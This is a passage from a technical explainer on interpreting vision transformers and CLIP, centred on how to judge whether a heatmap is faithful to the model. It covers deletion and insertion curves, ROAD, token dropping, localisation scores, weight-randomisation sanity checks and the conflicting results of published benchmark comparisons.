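where aᵢ is the attention weight, zᵢ the normalised token and W the head's combined value and output matrices. If the scale of the final normalisation stays fixed, each contribution can be converted separately into CLIP's shared space and compared with a text.

Take two heads and two patches, with these contributions to the match between an image and the text "a red car":

| | Car patch | Road patch | Both patches |
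|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Head B | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Both heads | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Adding up the heads' contributions at each position gives a heatmap, with 5 for the car and 0 for the road. Adding up one head's contributions across all positions gives that head's total. The researchers' TextSpan algorithm describes a head by searching a list of texts for those that best account for the head's outputs over many images. Some heads specialised in properties such as shape, colour or location. The researchers also reduced CLIP's reliance on misleading cues by removing the contributions of heads that carried those cues.

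This splits the direct contributions exactly, much like class activation mapping in a convolutional network. But like raw attention, it credits the token that delivered the content to [CLS], even if the content came from another patch. It also omits the contributions of components that influence the output only through later layers.

The same three researchers addressed part of this gap in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) by following a feed-forward unit's effect through later attention heads to the output. They found that each unit had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images and that many combined unrelated concepts. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) extended the approach to models without a text encoder in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*. They learned to map each component's contribution into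 CLIP's space, so the descriptions depend on how well that mapping preserves what the original model represents.

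## How can one tell whether a heatmap from a vision transformer is right?

A heatmap can be right in two senses. It is faithful if it marks the parts of the image that the model's output depends on, and it agrees with a human viewer if it marks the object or lesion that a person would point to. Many maps do both, because accurate models tend to rely on the object, but a map can have either property without the other.

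*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tumour classifier trained on X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. The model learns to classify by the cross, so a map that highlights the cross is faithful to the model, even though a doctor would call it wrong.

Suppose the X-ray has four regions: tumour, cross, lung and background. The model gives "tumour" a probability of 0.9 if the cross is visible and 0.1 if it isn't. Map A ranks the cross first, while Map B ranks the tumour first and the cross last.

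| Test | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Brightest point on the tumour | no | yes |

Map A passes the deletion and insertion tests, which measure faithfulness to the model. Only map B passes the third test, which compares the map with what a person sees.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes patches from the most important downwards and records the class probability after each step. If pₖ is the probability after removing k of n patches, the area under the curve is

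(1/n) × the sum over k = 1 to n of (pₖ₋₁ + pₖ)/2

For map A the probabilities are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an area of 0.2. For map B the probability stays at 0.9 until the last region disappears, so the area is 0.8. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds the patches in the same order, so a faithful map should produce a large area.

ROAD, a related score, compares two orders of removal:

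ROAD = the average over several removal levels of (p after removing the least important pixels − p after removing the most important pixels)

Map A scores 0.8 and map B scores −0.8 when one, two and three regions are removed. ROAD also fills the gaps with noisy blends of the surrounding pixels, which look less artificial than black squares.

These scores depend on the order in which the heatmap ranks the patches, but not on how bright each patch is in the heatmap. They also depend on the model's confidence, so a model with a lower deletion area than another doesn't necessarily have better maps. The scores can also miss redundant evidence. If the X-ray had two crosses and either one were enough for the model's prediction, removing the first would change nothing.

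The ranking of heatmap methods in a deletion test depends heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports this result for more than 15 methods on a ResNet50, tested on over 2,000 ImageNet images with replacements such as a single colour, noise, shuffled pixels and local averages. The rankings were also unstable for ViTs.

### What removal means on a vision transformer

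A deletion test on a ViT can drop the tokens of the removed patches, as Transformer Input Sampling does, instead of filling the patches with substitute pixels. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) proposes this as a remedy for missingness bias, the distortion that filled-in pixels cause in a model's predictions. In examples from *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), ViTs still classified partly masked images correctly when the masked tokens were dropped, while a ResNet-50 assigned the masked images to plausible but wrong classes.

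Attention masking has the same effect as dropping a token if it sets the attention paid to that token to zero in every layer. Neither technique carries over directly to Swin, because Swin merges neighbouring tokens, which requires a complete grid. Even on plain ViTs, researchers don't always drop or mask tokens. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), for example, tests a new ViT method by setting patches to zero.

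Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this choice matters. Their model classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It processed each slice of a scan with a DINOv3 ViT and combined the slices with a second transformer. They had 116 test samples and recorded the model's confidence after every 5% of removal. The table shows deletion areas, averaged over the three classes:

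| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the image | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient rollout is attention rollout with class gradients added, and HiResCAM is Grad-CAM without the averaging of gradients.

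With black patches, no method did much better than a random order. The black value was ten standard deviations below the mean, outside the range of the real images. All four areas in that column are also close to one third, the average expected if a three-class model's output no longer depends on the image. The black patches probably disrupted the model so much that their order hardly mattered.

Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking, partly because it separates the methods better. Separation alone doesn't make a test more accurate, and filling with the darkest value separated Grad-CAM from a random order almost as well. A better argument for attention masking is that it adds nothing unnatural to the image. Either Grad-CAM or gradient rollout came first, depending on the filling, but the differences were well within the confidence intervals. The model was only 57% accurate, so the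 ranking may differ for stronger models.

To test a heatmap by removing a patch, one has to remove it at the input or in every layer. Suppose a dog patch has content 1 and a grass patch has content 0. In layer 1, attention adds half of the dog's content to the grass token. In layer 2, [CLS] averages the two tokens and gets (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. If the dog patch is missing from the start, [CLS] gets 0. If its token is removed only after layer 1, [CLS] still gets 0.5 from the grass token. Removing it late therefore lowers the result by only 0.25, although the whole 0.75 came from the dog patch.

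Removing a token in a deep layer can also exaggerate the importance of its patch. If the token has a high norm, removing it may disrupt the model by deleting stored information or a constant term, even if the patch showed only sky.

### Localisation against masks

Localisation tests compare a map with a box or outline drawn by people. These are four common measures, where M is the map and G is the set of pixels in the labelled region:

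- *Pointing game:* the share of images in which the brightest pixel of M lies inside G.
- *IoU:* |T ∩ G| / |T ∪ G|, where T is the region left after applying a brightness threshold to M.
- *Energy share:* the sum of M inside G divided by the sum of M over the whole image.
- *Relevance rank accuracy:* the share of G covered by the K brightest pixels, where K is the number of pixels in G.

All of them need a chance level for comparison. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, show why in a benchmark of 13 methods on eight networks, with a stated sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They ran the pointing game with boxes around the objects and measured energy share with exact outlines. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

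| Network | Pointing game, box | Energy share, outline |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Random map | 0.61 | 0.18 |

The boxes covered 59% of the image on average, so even a random point would usually land inside one. Swin scored perfectly because the brightest point was always in the box, but about half of the map's total brightness lay outside the object. None of the gradient-based or CAM methods tested had an energy share above 0.60.

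EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with a linear form that takes less compute. It still ends with a 7 × 7 feature map, but Grad-CAM's brightest point landed in the box less often than a random point would. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to global mixing, because the final features varied much less across the image than Swin's did. A plain ViT also mixes globally, and Grad-CAM did well there, so global mixing can't be the whole explanation.

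A low score can also come from how researchers apply a method. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested five methods on nine convolutional networks and two ViTs. The table shows relevance rank accuracy. A random map's score would be about equal to the share of the image the mask covers.

| Images | Share covered by mask | ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM | ViT-B/16, input gradients | Pre-trained ResNet-50, Grad-CAM |
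|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.195 | 0.293 | 0.266 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.297 | 0.313 | 0.343 | 0.458 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.017 |

Grad-CAM on the ViT was close to chance on all three sets. For the ViTs, Cedro and Chlebus applied Grad-CAM at the second layer normalisation in the last block. If these models read the class from [CLS], Grad-CAM has no patch gradients there, so the result is weak evidence about how it performs at other layers.

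The localisation scores for collapsed lung are close to chance for the ResNet too, although both models classified these images fairly well. The area under the ROC curve was 0.83 for the ViT and 0.87 for the ResNet (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking). The models may have relied on something outside the marked region. Or the maps may be useful but slightly misplaced, which would score almost nothing because the masks are tiny. Localisation scores can't distinguish these explanations, but removing the marked region and measuring the change in the prediction could.

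Larger models did not reliably produce better maps. ViT-L/16 has more than three times as many parameters as ViT-B/16, but its Grad-CAM scores (0.203, 0.315 and 0.016) were nearly the same as the smaller model's.

### Randomising the weights

Some maps look convincing without depending on what the model has learned. An edge detector, for example, outlines a dog without using the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test that replaces the trained weights with random ones, either all at once, one layer at a time, or cumulatively from the output towards the input. The test then compares the new map with the original, for instance by correlating the ranks of their pixels. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the model learned. A second test trains a model on shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of the model trained on the correct labels.

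On a ViT, the result of a randomisation check depends on which weights researchers randomise. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) applies the cumulative check to DeiT but randomises only the linear layers inside the attention modules. The feed-forward layers stay trained, so a complete check should randomise them too. Residual connections also carry the patch embeddings past the randomised parts, so a map made from token activations may keep an object's outline even after much of the network has been randomised.

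*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes these checks as necessary but not sufficient. Raw attention, for example, can pass them even though its map is the same for every class, because randomising the query and key weights usually changes the map a lot. Cedro and Chlebus also report that pre-training generally made maps depend more on the learned weights but did not consistently improve localisation.

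Failing a randomisation check isn't conclusive either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights, and cites work in which the same method passed or failed depending on the task and the model. The check is most useful for ruling out a method whose map stays the same under every kind of randomisation.

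### Images with known causes

Nobody knows exactly which pixels a model relies on in an ordinary photograph, but synthetic images reduce this uncertainty. Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds did not appear in training. The models reached about 99% accuracy, which was only possible by using the shapes.

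The researchers applied ten explanation methods to three convolutional networks and Swin-Tiny. They scored each map by its cosine similarity with the true outline of the shape, then checked which of the usual tests agreed with this score. Average Drop, which keeps only the highlighted part of an image and measures the loss of confidence, agreed least. On ImageNet photographs, it gave competitive scores to a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels. ROAD correctly gave this map a low score.

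ROAD also agreed well with the FunnyBirds score, which is computed on images of synthetic birds with removable parts. The score combines tests of whether a map includes the parts the model needs, whether the importance it assigns them matches the effect of removing them, and whether the map changes appropriately with the class. Domeniconi and colleagues recommend their own composite score, which adds measures of compactness and self-consistency to ROAD. Their score did better than ROAD on the shapes and about as well on the birds.

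The outline is an imperfect reference for judging a heatmap, because a model could recognise a triangle from one corner. The study also didn't include a plain ViT, where the design would be especially useful. The backgrounds contain no information about the class, so if a heatmap highlights a background token, either attention has carried information there from the shape or the method has made an error. Removing the background patch at the input would show that the prediction doesn't depend on it. Elements, the synthetic dataset used to test spatial norms, would allow a similar experiment while controlling the object's position.

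### Independent comparisons of the methods

Grad-CAM's ranking varies more between studies than its popularity would suggest. Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, compared it with gradient rollout on four transformers. They fine-tuned each on images of blood cells and on breast ultrasound images, then tested the maps on 520 and 117 validation images. In each cell, the first number is for Grad-CAM and the second for gradient rollout:

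| Model | Blood cells, deletion | Blood cells, insertion | Ultrasound, deletion | Ultrasound, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.60 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.44 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.65 / 0.61 |
| DeiT | 0.38 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.45 | 0.61 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.62 |
| DINO | 0.27 / 0.36 | 0.75 / 0.45 | 0.51 / 0.60 | 0.72 / 0.62 |
| Swin | 0.82 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.69 / 0.50 |

Barekatain and Glocker write that Grad-CAM did better on all four architectures. Their numbers support this for DeiT and DINO, but gradient rollout had the better deletion score for ViT and Swin on both datasets. For Swin on ultrasound, Grad-CAM had the better insertion score, so the two metrics rank the methods in opposite order for the same model, images and maps.

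They also conclude that DINO is the easiest model to explain. It had the best Grad-CAM scores, but the models differ in size as well as training. The ViT is a Base model, DINO is a Small one, and DeiT and Swin are Tiny. Differences in confidence between the models also affect the areas. A fairer test would compare models of the same size, each against its own random order of removal.

On the breast MRI scans, Grad-CAM and gradient rollout were again the strongest class-specific methods, but their lead depended partly on having class information. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients, the deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than the 0.407 for plain last-layer attention. Comparing a class-specific map with an attention map therefore doesn't separate the quality of the method from the advantage of having class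 information.

Localisation in medical images produced nearly the opposite ranking. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* used ViT-B/16 models trained to detect bowel polyps, breast tumours, inflammation of the oesophagus and bone abnormalities. The models for each task started from either random weights or weights pre-trained with labels, DINO or MAE. Medical experts drew boxes on 50 images per task.

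In the 12 combinations with pre-trained weights, Chefer's method always had the highest IoU and Grad-CAM always had the lowest. In the pointing game, raw attention beat Chefer's method six times, lost four times and tied twice. Some of these differences are tiny, since one image changes a score by 0.02. The IoU scores can also mislead, because the researchers drew the smallest box around the brightest 5% of pixels, and a single stray spot, such as one from a high-norm token, could stretch that box across the image.

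The pre-training method affected the heatmaps even when the models had similar accuracy. On bone X-rays, the three pre-trained models were between 80.6% and 82.2% accurate. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the experts' box in 56% of images for the model pre-trained with labels, compared with 78% for DINO and 30% for MAE, which are both self-supervised. Self-supervised pre-training did not always produce better maps, and no pre-training method was best on every task.

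Nishankar and colleagues, by contrast, found that Grad-CAM had the best localisation of the methods they tested on ViT-B/16. It scored 0.93 on the pointing game, compared with 0.87 for LIME (which fits a simple model to altered copies of the image), 0.83 for AttnLRP and 0.64 for rollout. One likely reason for the conflict is that they applied Grad-CAM to the tokens at the first layer normalisation of the last block, while the medical study applied it to attention weights. The images also differed, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

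Nishankar and colleagues also took the absolute value of every map before scoring it, which makes evidence against a class as bright as evidence for it. This may put methods with signed scores, such as AttnLRP, at a disadvantage. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) ranks 23 methods with a deletion test designed to keep the altered images familiar to the model. It reports that the sign matters more than researchers had assumed.

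### How far rankings carry over between models

Nishankar and colleagues tested whether a method that works well on one architecture also works on another. They ranked the methods on each network by pointing-game score and correlated the rankings. The average correlation was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, it was only 0.17. Good results on a convolutional network are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a transformer.

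The exact correlation may be less certain than the stated sample size suggests. All 33 pointing-game scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02, which would be expected with 50 images but extremely unlikely with 1,000. The networks also differ in size, so architecture may not account for all of the disagreement.

Rankings also depend on the measure. When exact outlines replaced boxes, VarGrad, which measures how much input gradients vary under added noise, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. A nearly flat map can easily be stable under small changes to the image. On ViT-B/16, rollout's maps were the most stable under such changes, but they located objects barely better than chance.

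Faithfulness correlation, one of the faithfulness measures, gave almost no information. It replaces random sets of pixels and checks whether the sets with higher total importance cause larger changes in the output. Nishankar and colleagues used 20 sets per image, each with 224 of the 50,176 pixels. The average scores were all between −0.072 and 0.085 and did not differ significantly between the methods (p = 0.57).

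The setup can explain this result. With 20 sets, the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of about 1/√19 = 0.23, and the researchers observed 0.22 to 0.25. Each set also covered less than half a percent of the image, so the output probably changed little. The result is a good reason to distrust this test with these settings, but it doesn't show that all the maps are equally faithful.

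Such conflicts between measures are common. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, applied 20 measures to 17 methods and warned that disagreement between measures can make rankings of the methods unreliable. A study that reports only one measure can therefore favour a method, whether accidentally or deliberately.

### What a user can conclude from one map

Benchmark scores are averages, so even the best method can be wrong about a particular photograph. A single heatmap shows which patches a method ranks highly for one model, layer and class. It doesn't establish that the prediction depends on those patches, but testing this on a plain ViT takes little compute.

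Suppose a map highlights 20 of the 196 patches and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. Dropping the tokens of those 20 patches at the input lowers the probability to 0.3, while dropping other groups of 20 neighbouring patches leaves it at 0.85 on average. This is good evidence that the prediction depends on the highlighted region. If dropping the other groups also lowered the probability to about 0.3, there would be no evidence that the highlighted region matters more than the others.

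Running the model on only the 20 highlighted patches tests whether they are enough for the prediction without the rest of the image. A region can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary, as when the photograph shows two dogs and either one is enough for the prediction. Repeating the test for a rival class such as "wolf" shows whether the region supports "dog" in particular or affects both classes equally.

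None of these tests identifies which property of the region mattered. The patches might show the dog's fur, its outline or a collar, and finding out which one mattered requires changing one at a time. A faithful map also may not help the person who reads it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness score were all poor predictors of how much the maps helped people in practice. On ImageNet, none of the methods helped people more than the baseline did. If a map is meant to help doctors catch the model's mistakes, the developers need to test whether doctors catch more of them with the map than without it.
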